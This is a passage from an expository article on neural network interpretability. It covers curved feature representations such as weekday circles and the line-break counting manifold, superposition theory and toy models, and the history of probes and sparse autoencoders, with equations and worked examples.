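as latitude and longitude might roughly be for place names. It also happens if the distribution is a mixture in which some inputs activate only one part, as with a separate coordinate for each breed of dog. A feature that cannot be divided in either way is irreducible. Points around a circle are a good example. Once the horizontal coordinate is known, only two vertical positions remain possible, so the coordinates aren't independent, and no rotation of the circle changes that.

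To search for such features, they grouped the dictionary entries that point in similar directions in sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, their measure of irreducibility ranked the days of the week 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. All three formed circles in calendar order.

They then tested whether models use the circles by asking questions such as what day is two days from Monday and what month is four months from January. Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions right, although it has the circles too, so having them is not enough to do the arithmetic.

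For the two more capable models, the researchers fitted a probe that maps day number $\alpha$ to the point

$$\big(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\big).$$

The researchers moved the activation for the day in the question to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire layer's activations with those from a question about the other day. When they tried other points in the plane, the model's answer depended mostly on the angle.

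*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds the numbers and then converts the sum to a day or month, rather than turning the circle two steps to add two days. When asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February.

They located the addition in the MLP of layer 18, at the last token of the question. Just before that MLP, they could replace the month with one from another question and get the answer they predicted more than 95% of the time. When they did the same just after it, the success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, which suggests that the model had already combined the month with the number. But they could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that position until layers 22 to 25.

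Stronger evidence comes from transplanting activations between tasks. When researchers moved the relevant part of the activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they moved activations from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, it answered 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. The model often failed on questions like "twenty months after October", but when the researchers transplanted activations from the month questions it got wrong into a sum, it gave the correct total 63% of the time (30, in this example). In those cases it had added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month. The researchers traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer. The same neurons also handle weekdays, hours and plain sums.

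The two studies are compatible, though they used slightly different versions of Llama. Engels and colleagues changed the circle at the word for the day or month, where it identifies the starting point. Feucht and colleagues studied the later position where the model does the addition. The circle can affect the answer by supplying one of the numbers, even if the model doesn't use the circle to add them. A claim that a model uses a feature is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the model uses the feature for.

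### Counting characters along a curve

The most detailed study of a curved feature concerns line breaks. Many emails, court rulings and files of source code have a maximum line width, and a model that predicts such text has to predict where each line ends. It receives tokens, with no indication of how many characters each contains. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published online by Anthropic in October 2025) explains much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks.

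In one of their prompts, lines are at most 50 characters long, and the last line is 42 characters long after "also called". The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten more characters including its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. If the next word is "tin" instead, it fits. To study the mechanism more widely, the researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model placed the breaks correctly with high probability at every width.

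A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the number of characters so far in the line with an $R^2$ of 0.985, meaning it accounts for 98.5% of the variation. A probe can score this well even if the count is represented as a curve, provided some weighted sum of the curve's coordinates rises steadily along it. The score therefore doesn't show that the count is a single direction, with larger counts further along it.

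Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the averages. In those dimensions, the averages lie along a twisting curve, something like a helix. A dictionary of 10 million features contained ten that follow the count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons in animals' brains that respond to particular locations.

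Two interventions showed that the model uses the curve. The first removed the subspace that contains it, which damaged predictions much more when the next token was a line break than when it was not. The second, in the prompt about aluminium, replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for a different count, and this changed whether the model broke the line. Altering only the six dimensions was enough to have this effect.

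Why would training produce a curve when a straight line seems simpler? One reason is precision. To keep 150 counts distinguishable on a line, the model would need either very long vectors for the high counts or very small gaps between neighbours. The other reason is that attention heads compare things with dot products. If the current count $i$ and the line width $k$ were both multiples of the same direction, their dot product would be proportional to $ik$, which keeps growing and doesn't peak when the numbers are close. On a circle, a head can turn one representation by a fixed amount before comparing. With an angle of $\omega$ per character, the dot product is

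$$\cos\big(\omega(i - k + \varepsilon)\big),$$

which is largest when the line is $\varepsilon$ characters short of full. The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but the model has "boundary heads" that work much like this. In the residual stream, the vectors for a count and a line width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, where 1 would mean the same direction. After a boundary head's query and key weights have transformed them, the similarity is close to 1 for pairs in which the count is slightly below the width.

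One such head on its own would not separate some distances, such as 5 and 17 characters left. The model has several, each with a different $\varepsilon$, and their combined output separates the distances. Near the end of the network, the number of characters left and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Such a boundary, derived from average activations, scored 0.91 on real text, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

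The researchers also used their account to interfere with the model's predictions. Attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break sometimes attend instead to the characters "@@", which mark positions in files that record changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the prompt about aluminium, without changing the length of the line, disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. The researchers then tried 180 pairs of characters, and most had only a moderate effect. The few with a large effect mostly looked like code, and pairs that drew the heads' attention away tended to be more disruptive. The researchers would probably not have thought of this test if their description had merely fitted the original data.

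### One feature or many

The character count could be one curved feature or ten ordinary ones, which Gurnee and colleagues regard as two descriptions of the same object. Two or three of the ten dictionary features are active at a time, and their strengths are enough to reconstruct the curve closely. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up study, found position features with similar hill-shaped responses in openly available models.

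The arrangement closely resembles the coarse coding that Hinton and his co-authors described in 1986, in which units with broad, overlapping zones locate a dot precisely. The main difference is that the overlapping units here are dictionary features rather than neurons.

The ten features are easier to find than the curve but harder to understand. Gurnee and colleagues first worked without a dictionary and made little progress, partly because they trained probes for single directions, and for a mixture of position and line width, which the model represents separately. The dictionary features then led them to the curve. An explanation that uses only the features has to list many interactions among them, while the geometric explanation needs one rotation. They call this extra complexity a "complexity tax".

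Olah had already concluded that a curved feature can be consistent with the linear representation hypothesis. In Anthropic's July 2024 notes, he wrote that the earlier definition had combined two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. He thought only the second was essential. It requires that a model combine features by adding them and express a feature's intensity by scaling it. A curved feature can satisfy both conditions. Each point on the curve defines a ray from the origin, and these rays form an infinite family of one-dimensional features.

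Olah suggested that continuity would make such a family a single feature. If a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for one continuous feature. Engels and colleagues had already reported something similar in Mistral 7B, where "very early" moved a day's representation towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues later strengthened the case in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026). They fitted a smooth curve through the activations for the seven days. Steering along the curve changed the model's output smoothly, and distances along it matched distances between the outputs.

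Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, then tested the gaps between the days directly. Most of their detailed results come from Llama-3.1-8B. Steering late in the network, at layer 28, gave a fairly smooth response, as in the earlier study. When they steered at layer 2, so that most of the network still had to process the change, the output barely moved near each day and shifted quickly in between, which looks like seven separate states.

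They also looked for anything that might occupy the gaps between days on the circle. Times of day moved an activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by less than 0.02 hours. The model does represent the time of day, but along a separate early–late direction outside the plane of the circle, where a push of the same size changed the prediction by one to two hours.

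Uncertainty about the day did not fill the gaps between the spokes either. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed close to one day's spoke and moved towards the centre of the circle as the two days became more equally likely. Activations from almost 33,000 web page excerpts formed seven clusters once the researchers subtracted a shift that context applied to all seven days together. That shift caused most of the scatter that had made the activations appear spread all over the plane.

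By Olah's test, then, the days of the week look more like seven features arranged in a circle than one circular feature. This evidence is limited because the scores for the words "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on account for much, but not all, of the step-like response, and because weekdays are already a discrete concept, as Gupta and colleagues point out. The character count is a better candidate for a single feature. Although its values are whole numbers, the model distinguishes many counts between the peaks of the ten dictionary features, and those peaks do not mark ten special counts.

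Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, propose a formula with room for both cases:

$$h = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i).$$

Each $m_i$ is a point on a curve or surface that belongs to one concept, $f_i$ places that point in activation space, and $S$ is the small set of concepts active at the time. If every shape is a ray, the formula reduces to the ordinary weighted sum. Bhalla and colleagues want interpretability researchers to treat such shapes as their basic units, although they present the formula as a model to reason with and admit that the word "manifold" is "partly hope". Their evidence includes smooth curves and surfaces for ages, temperatures and colours in Llama-3.1-8B, and outputs that change smoothly when they steer from one value to another. The weekday experiments weaken the support from smooth steering, because the same circle can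 give smooth results in a late layer and abrupt ones in an early layer.

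## Superposition: more features than dimensions

Whether features are straight rays or points on a curve, a model has to fit them all into a space with a fixed number of dimensions. Most interpretability researchers think language models represent more features than they have dimensions. The researchers call this superposition, a word connectionists had already used for something else.

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), Smolensky used superposition to represent "and". If one pattern of activity stands for proposition $a$ and another for $b$, their sum stands for "$a$ and $b$". The method works only if different conjunctions have different sums. Smolensky could guarantee this by making the patterns linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, but he considered that a demanding restriction, because $n$ independent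 patterns need at least $n$ units. Sometimes no choice of patterns can keep the sums distinct. For example, if a two-letter string is the sum of one vector for its first letter and another for its second, then "ax" plus "by" always equals "bx" plus "ay".

In the sense that Elhage and colleagues made standard in 2022, superposition means representing more features than a layer has dimensions. The directions of $n$ features form the columns of a matrix $W$ with $m$ rows, one for each dimension. If $n$ is larger than $m$, the directions cannot be independent and $W^\top W$ has no inverse, so there is no guarantee that the feature values can be recovered from their sum. A layer that adds up three features along three perpendicular directions uses superposition in Smolensky's sense but not in the 2022 sense.

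Smolensky had also worked out the error that overlap causes. If the vectors that mark the parts of a structure are not perpendicular, a network that reads one part out of the sum also picks up some of the other parts, each in proportion to the cosine of the angle between its vector and the vector of the part being read. He called this effect intrusion, and interpretability researchers call it interference.

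### Why there is room

A space of $m$ dimensions has only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it can have vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. The dot product of two random unit vectors is a sum of $m$ small terms, each as likely to be negative as positive. Most of the sum cancels, which leaves a typical size of $1/\sqrt m$, or 0.01 in a space of 10,000 dimensions. The chance that it exceeds some limit $\varepsilon$ in size is at most $2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$. Among $N$ random vectors there are about $N^2/2$ pairs, so the expected number of pairs above the limit stays below one as long as

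$$N < e^{m\varepsilon^2/4}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula allows about 72 billion directions in $m = 10{,}000$ dimensions, but it does not guarantee even two in 100 dimensions.

Even if the feature directions fit in the space, the features may not be readable. If $k$ features are active at strength 1 along random directions in $m$ dimensions, the dot product with an inactive feature's direction is a sum of $k$ small overlaps, typically about $\sqrt{k/m}$ in size. In 10,000 dimensions, ten active features produce a false signal of about 0.03, while 2,500 produce one of about 0.5, half as strong as a real feature. How reliably features can be read therefore depends much more on how many are active together than on how many exist.

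Compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, makes this more exact. A decoder can recover a vector with $n$ entries, at most $k$ of them nonzero, from roughly $k\log(n/k)$ numbers. For a million features with 100 active at a time, that is about 900, up to a constant factor. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) adds to the linear representation hypothesis the requirement that the matrix of feature directions be well behaved enough for recovery to work.

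Compressed sensing, however, relies on powerful decoders that search for the best sparse explanation of the measurements, while a neuron in the next layer gets only one weighted sum. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) calculates that if features must be readable linearly, the number of dimensions has to grow roughly with the square of $k$ instead of with $k$ itself. Adding a bias and a nonlinearity to the readout hardly helps. The number of storable features is still exponential in the number of dimensions.

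The same paper shows that each feature's writing direction has to be nearly perpendicular to the reading directions of the other features. Two writing directions can overlap considerably without harm. Features that point in similar directions therefore do not necessarily interfere.

Exponential growth also depends on $k$ staying fixed as features are added. If each feature is active with a fixed probability $p$, adding features increases the number active at once. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of features can then grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. Leaving out constants, the bound is about 22 features per dimension when each feature is active 1% of the time, and 145 at 0.1%.

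### The toy model

None of this shows that training would find such an arrangement. Elhage and colleagues tested that with a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ invented features. Each is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into $m$ dimensions and tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

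ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the function that sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by how important each feature is:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

Without the ReLU, the network never stores more than $m$ features. Its loss then behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1-\|W_i\|^2\big)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_i\cdot W_j)^2,$$

where the first term rewards representing a feature and the second penalises every overlap. With the ReLU, and a single active feature of strength 1, the penalty changes to $\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j + b_j)^2$. Negative overlaps now cost nothing, and a negative bias can cancel small positive ones. The full penalty returns only when several features are active together, which is rare if the features are sparse.

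The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension. The network can keep the first feature and always output the average value for the second, which gives a loss of $p/3 - p^2/4$, where $p$ is the probability that a feature is active. Or it can store the two in opposite directions, $+1$ and $-1$. It then recovers each feature perfectly when only that feature is active, and makes errors only when both are active, for a loss of $p^2/3$. Sharing the dimension gives the lower loss whenever $p$ is below $4/7$. At $p = 0.1$, dropping a feature gives about nine times the loss of sharing. The change from one arrangement to the other was also abrupt in the trained networks, and Elhage and colleagues compare it to a phase change.

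With 20 features and five dimensions, the network at first keeps the five most important features and drops the rest. As the features become sparser, it starts to store the less important ones in opposite pairs. At high sparsity, all the features share dimensions, including the most important ones.

### Five features in two dimensions

Five equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions settle into a regular pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. If the vectors have length 1, each has a dot product of 1 with itself, $\cos 72° = 0.31$ with each of its two neighbours, and $\cos 144° = -0.81$ with the other two. A bias of $-0.31$ is just enough to cancel the overlap with a neighbour.

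When one feature is active at strength 1, its own output is $1 - 0.31 = 0.69$. Its two neighbours have outputs of $0.31 - 0.31 = 0$, and the other two get $-0.81 - 0.31$, which the ReLU sets to zero. Only the correct feature has a nonzero output, but that output is too low. Trained networks largely correct this with longer vectors. At a length of 1.2 and a bias of $-0.45$, the output is about 1.

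If two neighbours are active, each receives $1 + 0.31 - 0.31 = 1$ and the other three stay at zero, so the answer is perfect. Two features that are not neighbours are a disaster. Each receives

$$1 - 0.81 - 0.31 = -0.12,$$

so both vanish. The feature that lies between them receives $0.31 + 0.31 - 0.31 = 0.31$ and appears in the output although it was absent from the input. (With the longer vectors, the false feature comes out stronger, at 0.45.) Thorpe's dense code failed in much the same way with two objects in view.

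The pentagon is worthwhile because two features that are not neighbours, the combination that causes serious errors, are rarely active together. If each feature is active 5% of the time, as in one of Elhage and colleagues' experiments, about 20% of inputs have exactly one active feature and about 1% have exactly two that are not neighbours. The arrangement also depends on how often each feature is active. When the researchers made one of the five features about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network no longer represented the rare feature.

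Larger toy networks divide their features into small groups, such as opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons, and place the groups at right angles to one another so that features interfere only with others in their group. Elhage and colleagues thought this geometry might be "too elegant to be true" of networks in general. They found it more plausible that superposition itself carries over, and perhaps also its link to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. Because every feature overlaps slightly with others, small changes to many of them can add up to a large error in one. The toy network's vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed.

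### Computing with features in superposition

The toy model only has to return its input, but a language model also has to compute with its features, so Elhage and colleagues trained another network to output the absolute value of each feature. This normally takes two neurons per feature, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. They gave the network 100 features and 40 neurons. When the features were dense, each neuron served one feature. When each feature was active only once in a thousand inputs, every neuron served many features, and the network still produced a useful approximation. *Compressed Computation* (2025) objects that the computation in early toy set-ups like this one is largely trivial.

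Detecting pairs of features is harder, but a network must do it to respond to "black and circle" and not to either alone. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) constructed a single MLP layer that detects all $m(m-1)/2$ pairs among $m$ features, with a small error, using about $m^{2/3}$ neurons. Ignoring logarithmic factors, that means 100 neurons for the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 features. The construction works even if the input features are themselves in superposition. In a deep network the small errors would build up from layer to layer, so they added layers that correct them. With these extra layers, a network of width $d$ can emulate a sparse circuit about $d^{1.5}$ wide.

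There is a ceiling on this, and it is far lower than the one for storage. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, derive it by counting. Suppose that a network must be able, given the right weights, to detect any list of $m'$ pairs that someone might choose. Different lists need different weights, and there are so many lists that specifying one takes on the order of $m'\log m'$ bits. A network with $n$ neurons has about $n^2$ weights. If each holds a few bits, then

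$$n^2 \gtrsim m'\log m',$$

so $n$ neurons can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ features. The argument holds for any activation function and still works if the network makes some errors. Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to the limit, with about $\sqrt{m'}\,\log m'$ neurons.

Hänni and colleagues' layer can use fewer neurons than this limit seems to allow because it detects every pair, so its weights don't have to record which pairs to detect.

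Ignoring constants, 10,000 neurons can compute at most about 10 million features, while 72 billion nearly perpendicular directions are available for storing features. These results concern yes-or-no features and simple logical functions, and language models may do much that doesn't fit that description. Still, the counting argument is general enough that I would not expect graded features to close a gap this large.

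### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemantic neurons first led researchers to suspect superposition. If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. But neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and two features with strengths $x$ and $y$, and that the neurons' activations are

$$a_1 = 2x + y, \qquad a_2 = x + 2y.$$

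Both neurons respond to both features, but there are no more features than neurons. A later layer can therefore recover both features exactly, using $x = (2a_1 - a_2)/3$ and $y = (2a_2 - a_1)/3$. Elhage and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which every neuron helps represent every feature and all the features are still perpendicular.

Superposition prevents researchers from separating all of a layer's features with a single change of coordinates, which would otherwise work. The layer has more features than dimensions, and a change of coordinates keeps the number of dimensions the same. Researchers therefore need a dictionary with more entries than the layer has dimensions.

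A neuron may also look polysemantic because it responds to a single property that people fail to recognise. For example, a neuron that tracked tax deductions would be active on mortgages, charities and home offices. The code may be nonlinear, so that no fixed direction represents the feature. Or training may produce neurons that mix features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence for superposition, and in 2026 researchers reopened the question of whether MLP neurons are in superposition.

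### Evidence from trained language models

All the evidence that language models have more features than dimensions is indirect, because nobody has a list of a model's true features to count.

In 2018, before the toy model, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues reported that the embedding of an ambiguous word such as "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its separate meanings, and that a sparse-coding method could recover those vectors from a shared set of about 2,000. The researchers chose the size of that set, so it does not show how many directions the embeddings contain. A sum of meaning vectors is superposition in Smolensky's sense regardless of how many directions there are.

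In 2023, Wes Gurnee and colleagues trained probes that could read only a few neurons of the Pythia language models. Many neurons were polysemantic, but small groups of them picked out a concept cleanly. The two-neuron layer described above would give the same result, though it has no superposition.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) asked whether superposition could explain scaling laws, the regular fall in a language model's prediction error, or loss, as the model gets larger. They trained versions of the toy model in which the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $1/i^\alpha$, and controlled the amount of superposition by making training shrink or lengthen the feature vectors.

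With little superposition, the loss comes from the features that the network leaves out. It falls roughly as $1/m^{\alpha-1}$ for $\alpha$ above 1, so the rate depends heavily on how often the rare features occur. With strong superposition, the network represents every feature and the loss comes from overlaps between their vectors. The typical squared overlap between crowded vectors is about $1/m$, and the loss also falls as about $1/m$ for a wide range of feature frequencies.

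Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the unembedding matrix as the feature's direction. The mean squared overlap between directions fell roughly as $1/m$. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as $1/m^{0.91 \pm 0.04}$, close to the predicted exponent of 1. Token frequencies have an $\alpha$ of about 1, so weak superposition would predict an exponent near zero.

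The overlaps alone are weak evidence, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens cannot have independent directions in a few thousand dimensions, and random vectors also have a mean squared overlap of $1/m$. The exponent is more informative, but it could have other explanations. Wider models are usually deeper too, and Liu and colleagues accept that some of the loss comes from processing in the layers. Their account holds only if that part shrinks at a similar rate. In another theory, the same exponent arises because many components do the same job and their noise averages out, although Liu and colleagues think this applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need. The study provides good evidence against the simplest picture without superposition, in which a model represents its most common tokens perfectly and ignores the rest. It provides much less evidence about the features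 inside the model, which are not tokens and whose frequencies nobody knows.

### Features that occur together

Most of the toy experiments used features that occur independently, but in real text "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together. Elhage and colleagues also tested some correlated features. When features always occurred together, the network placed them at right angles if possible and side by side otherwise. When features never occurred together, it placed them in opposite directions.

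Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of network on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a Wikipedia passage, and the network had to rebuild the list from far fewer dimensions. They found that interference can help. When "December" is active, its overlap with "Christmas" adds to the evidence for "Christmas", usually correctly. When all twelve months are present, their contributions almost cancel, so a list of months does not produce a false "Christmas".

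In the clearest case, the network could hardly rebuild the word "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but did much better in real passages. In 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved the result. In the 1986 example of the rose and its smell, the connections similarly filled in what the input left out. When a passage had similar words but no "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed most of the false signal, so the network used both mechanisms for the same word.

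Weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, favours storing only the $m$ strongest patterns of co-occurrence, which takes a total squared length of $m$ however many words there are. Keeping every word separate and filtering out the interference takes a vector of length about 1 for each word, so the total grows with the number of words.

The month vectors formed a circle in calendar order because neighbouring months occur together more often. The same cause may explain the circles that Engels and colleagues found in language models. Their interventions showed that Mistral 7B uses its circles, but not why training produced them. Prieto and colleagues count the months as superposed because their directions overlap and a decoder can still recover them. Elhage and colleagues require more features than dimensions, so in a network with 1,000 dimensions the full vocabulary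 of 10,000 words would qualify, but the twelve months on their own would not.

Similar shapes can also arise without correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to work out the compass direction from one American city to another, with each pair of cities appearing only once, and it learned a map of the cities. When they kept only the two map coordinates and fixed everything else at its average, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. Removing the coordinates cut it to 22%. The network arranged the cities as a map because it needed their positions for the calculation. A circle or a map inside a language model could have either origin, and its shape alone is not enough to tell which. Prieto and colleagues' networks were far simpler than language models, so they show that correlations can produce such shapes, not that they did so in any particular model.

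A more direct test would be to predict a language model's mistakes. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) argues that superposition in real models loses information, so a model should make more errors when an input combines features whose directions interfere. This would be the same failure as in the pentagon, on a larger scale. But features with similar directions often have similar meanings, and a model might confuse similar things even if it had a separate dimension for each. A convincing test would have to compare combinations that are equally similar in meaning and equally rare in text, but differ in how much their directions overlap.

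## Finding features: probes, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Connectionists also had to make sense of activations without labels, and they looked for structure in them with standard statistics.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, used backpropagation to train a network called NETtalk to take in seven letters at a time and output the sound of the middle one. The version they analysed got 95% of the sounds right on 1,000 common words. About a fifth of its 80 hidden units were highly active on any given input. One unit responded only to vowels, but most contributed to several pronunciation regularities.

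Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore analysed the whole layer at once. They averaged the hidden activations for each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, then grouped the averages by hierarchical cluster analysis, which joins the most similar vectors first and keeps merging groups until they form a single tree. The tree separated vowels from consonants completely. Below that, it grouped vowels mainly by letter and consonants more by sound. Two more networks, trained from different random starting weights, ended up with completely different weights. Sejnowski and Rosenberg could not match units between networks, but the trees were nearly the same. They concluded that the properties that stay constant across such networks belong to groups of units.

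The training targets already contained most of the distinction between vowels and consonants, because the network's output units stood for properties such as "nasal" and vowel height. The network therefore discovered less than the split suggests. *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, a follow-up analysis, provides better evidence because it found vowels arranged by height and place of articulation even without articulatory features.

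Elman (1990) applied the same method to a network that predicted the next word in very short sentences. Each of its 29 words had its own input unit, so nothing in the input marked "cat" as a noun or an animal. Elman averaged the activations of the 150 hidden units over every occurrence of each word and clustered the averages. The resulting tree separated verbs from nouns, then animate nouns from inanimate ones, and humans from animals.

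A colleague, Tony Plate, warned Elman that averaging could produce such a tree even in a network that had learned nothing. The hidden units respond to the preceding words as well as the current one, and words of the same category tend to follow the same kinds of words, so their averages would be similar even without learning. Elman printed the warning in a footnote and recommended clustering individual occurrences as a check. In another test, he replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", without further training, and "zog" took the place of "man" in the tree. The network had learned nothing about "zog", so its position must have come from the words before it. Elman wanted to show how much context contributes, but the result also illustrates Plate's concern.

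Clustering shows which inputs a network treats alike, but not which directions separate them. Elman used principal component analysis on his 1991 network, the one with the long-distance verb agreement. This method finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to those already found. The second component tracked whether the main subject was singular or plural. In "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", the network's states differed along this component until the main verb, then converged. The component resembles what would now be called a feature direction. But principal components must be perpendicular, so the method cannot separate features in superposition.

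### Probes and differences of means

Elman knew that number mattered before he went looking for it. A researcher who already has a property in mind can use a supervised method, which starts from texts labelled as having the property or not. A linear probe then fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

is close to 1 for activations $h$ from texts with the property and close to 0 for the rest. A simpler method subtracts the average activation of one group from that of the other:

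$$d = \bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}}.$$

A probe and a difference of means can give different directions. Suppose that a property $y$ adds to the first coordinate only, while an unrelated quantity $z$ adds to both, so that $h = (y+z,\ z)$. If $z$ has the same average in both groups, the difference of means is $(1, 0)$. The model writes the property along this direction, but projecting $h$ onto it gives $y+z$, which is a poor measure of $y$ if $z$ varies a lot. The best probe is $(1,-1)$, since subtracting the second coordinate from the first leaves $y$. However, steering with the probe's direction would lower $z$ as well as raise $y$. A probe is therefore usually better for detecting a property, while a difference of means is often safer for steering.

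A linear probe with 4,000 dimensions can generally fit any labelling of 1,000 texts, even a random one, so high accuracy on those texts proves nothing. The probe has to work on texts it was not fitted to, preferably of another kind. If most of the false statements in a dataset contain "not", a probe for falsehood may simply detect negation and still score well on new examples from the same dataset. Even if a probe passes these tests, ablation or steering is needed to establish whether the model uses the information.

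The more basic limitation is that probes find only properties that someone thought to label. To list every property a model represents, or to find ones nobody expected, researchers need a method that works without labels.

### Sparse coding

The method they settled on came from research on vision. Cells in the first visual area of the cortex respond to edges at a particular place, angle and scale. In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether an efficient code for natural scenes would look like that. They described each small image patch $I$ as a weighted sum of learned patterns $\phi_i$, and minimised

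$$\sum_{x,y}\Big(I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(a_i/\sigma).$$

The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the patch. The second penalizes activity spread over many coefficients $a_i$. One of the functions tried for $S$ was the absolute value, and $\sigma$ is a scaling constant.

Principal components of such patches mostly extend over the whole patch and look nothing like the responses of the cells. Sparse coding, trained on patches from ten photographs of the American northwest, produced 192 patterns, nearly all of them localised edges. Olshausen and Field also tested the method on artificial images built from known patterns, and it recovered those patterns even when they were not perpendicular. A dictionary can therefore have more entries than the data has dimensions, as superposition requires. Olshausen and Field examined that case in *Sparse coding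 with an overcomplete basis set* (1997).

Researchers applied sparse coding to word vectors well before they applied it to large language models. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) list several of these early studies in *From superposition to sparse codes*. In one from 2012, people had to find the word that did not belong in a group drawn from one dimension of the code. They succeeded about 92% of the time when the code was sparse and 46% when it came from a standard method related to principal components. A 2021 study applied sparse coding to the layers of a transformer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explains the reasoning behind this work, which is that if activations are sums of a few directions out of many, then finding the features means learning a sparse dictionary.

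### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

Olshausen and Field's algorithm searches for the best coefficients for each image. A sparse autoencoder replaces this search with a single layer of weights, which makes it fast enough to run on billions of activations.

The encoder gives each dictionary feature a strength. Feature $i$ has a reading direction $e_i$ and a bias $b_i$, and its strength is

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i^\top h + b_i).$$

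The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's writing direction $d_i$ and adds up the results, together with a constant vector $c$:

$$\hat h = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\|d_i\|.$$

The first part is the reconstruction loss and the second is the sparsity penalty. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making every strength tiny and every direction long.

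Take an activation space with two dimensions and a dictionary of three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

Suppose the encoder uses the same three directions, all biases are zero and $\lambda = 0.1$. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 2, the activation is $h = (2, 0)$. Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns $(2, 0)$, a perfect reconstruction with a penalty of 0.2. Strengths of 3, 1 and 1 would also reconstruct $(2, 0)$ perfectly, but with a penalty of 0.5, so the first solution is preferred only because of the penalty.

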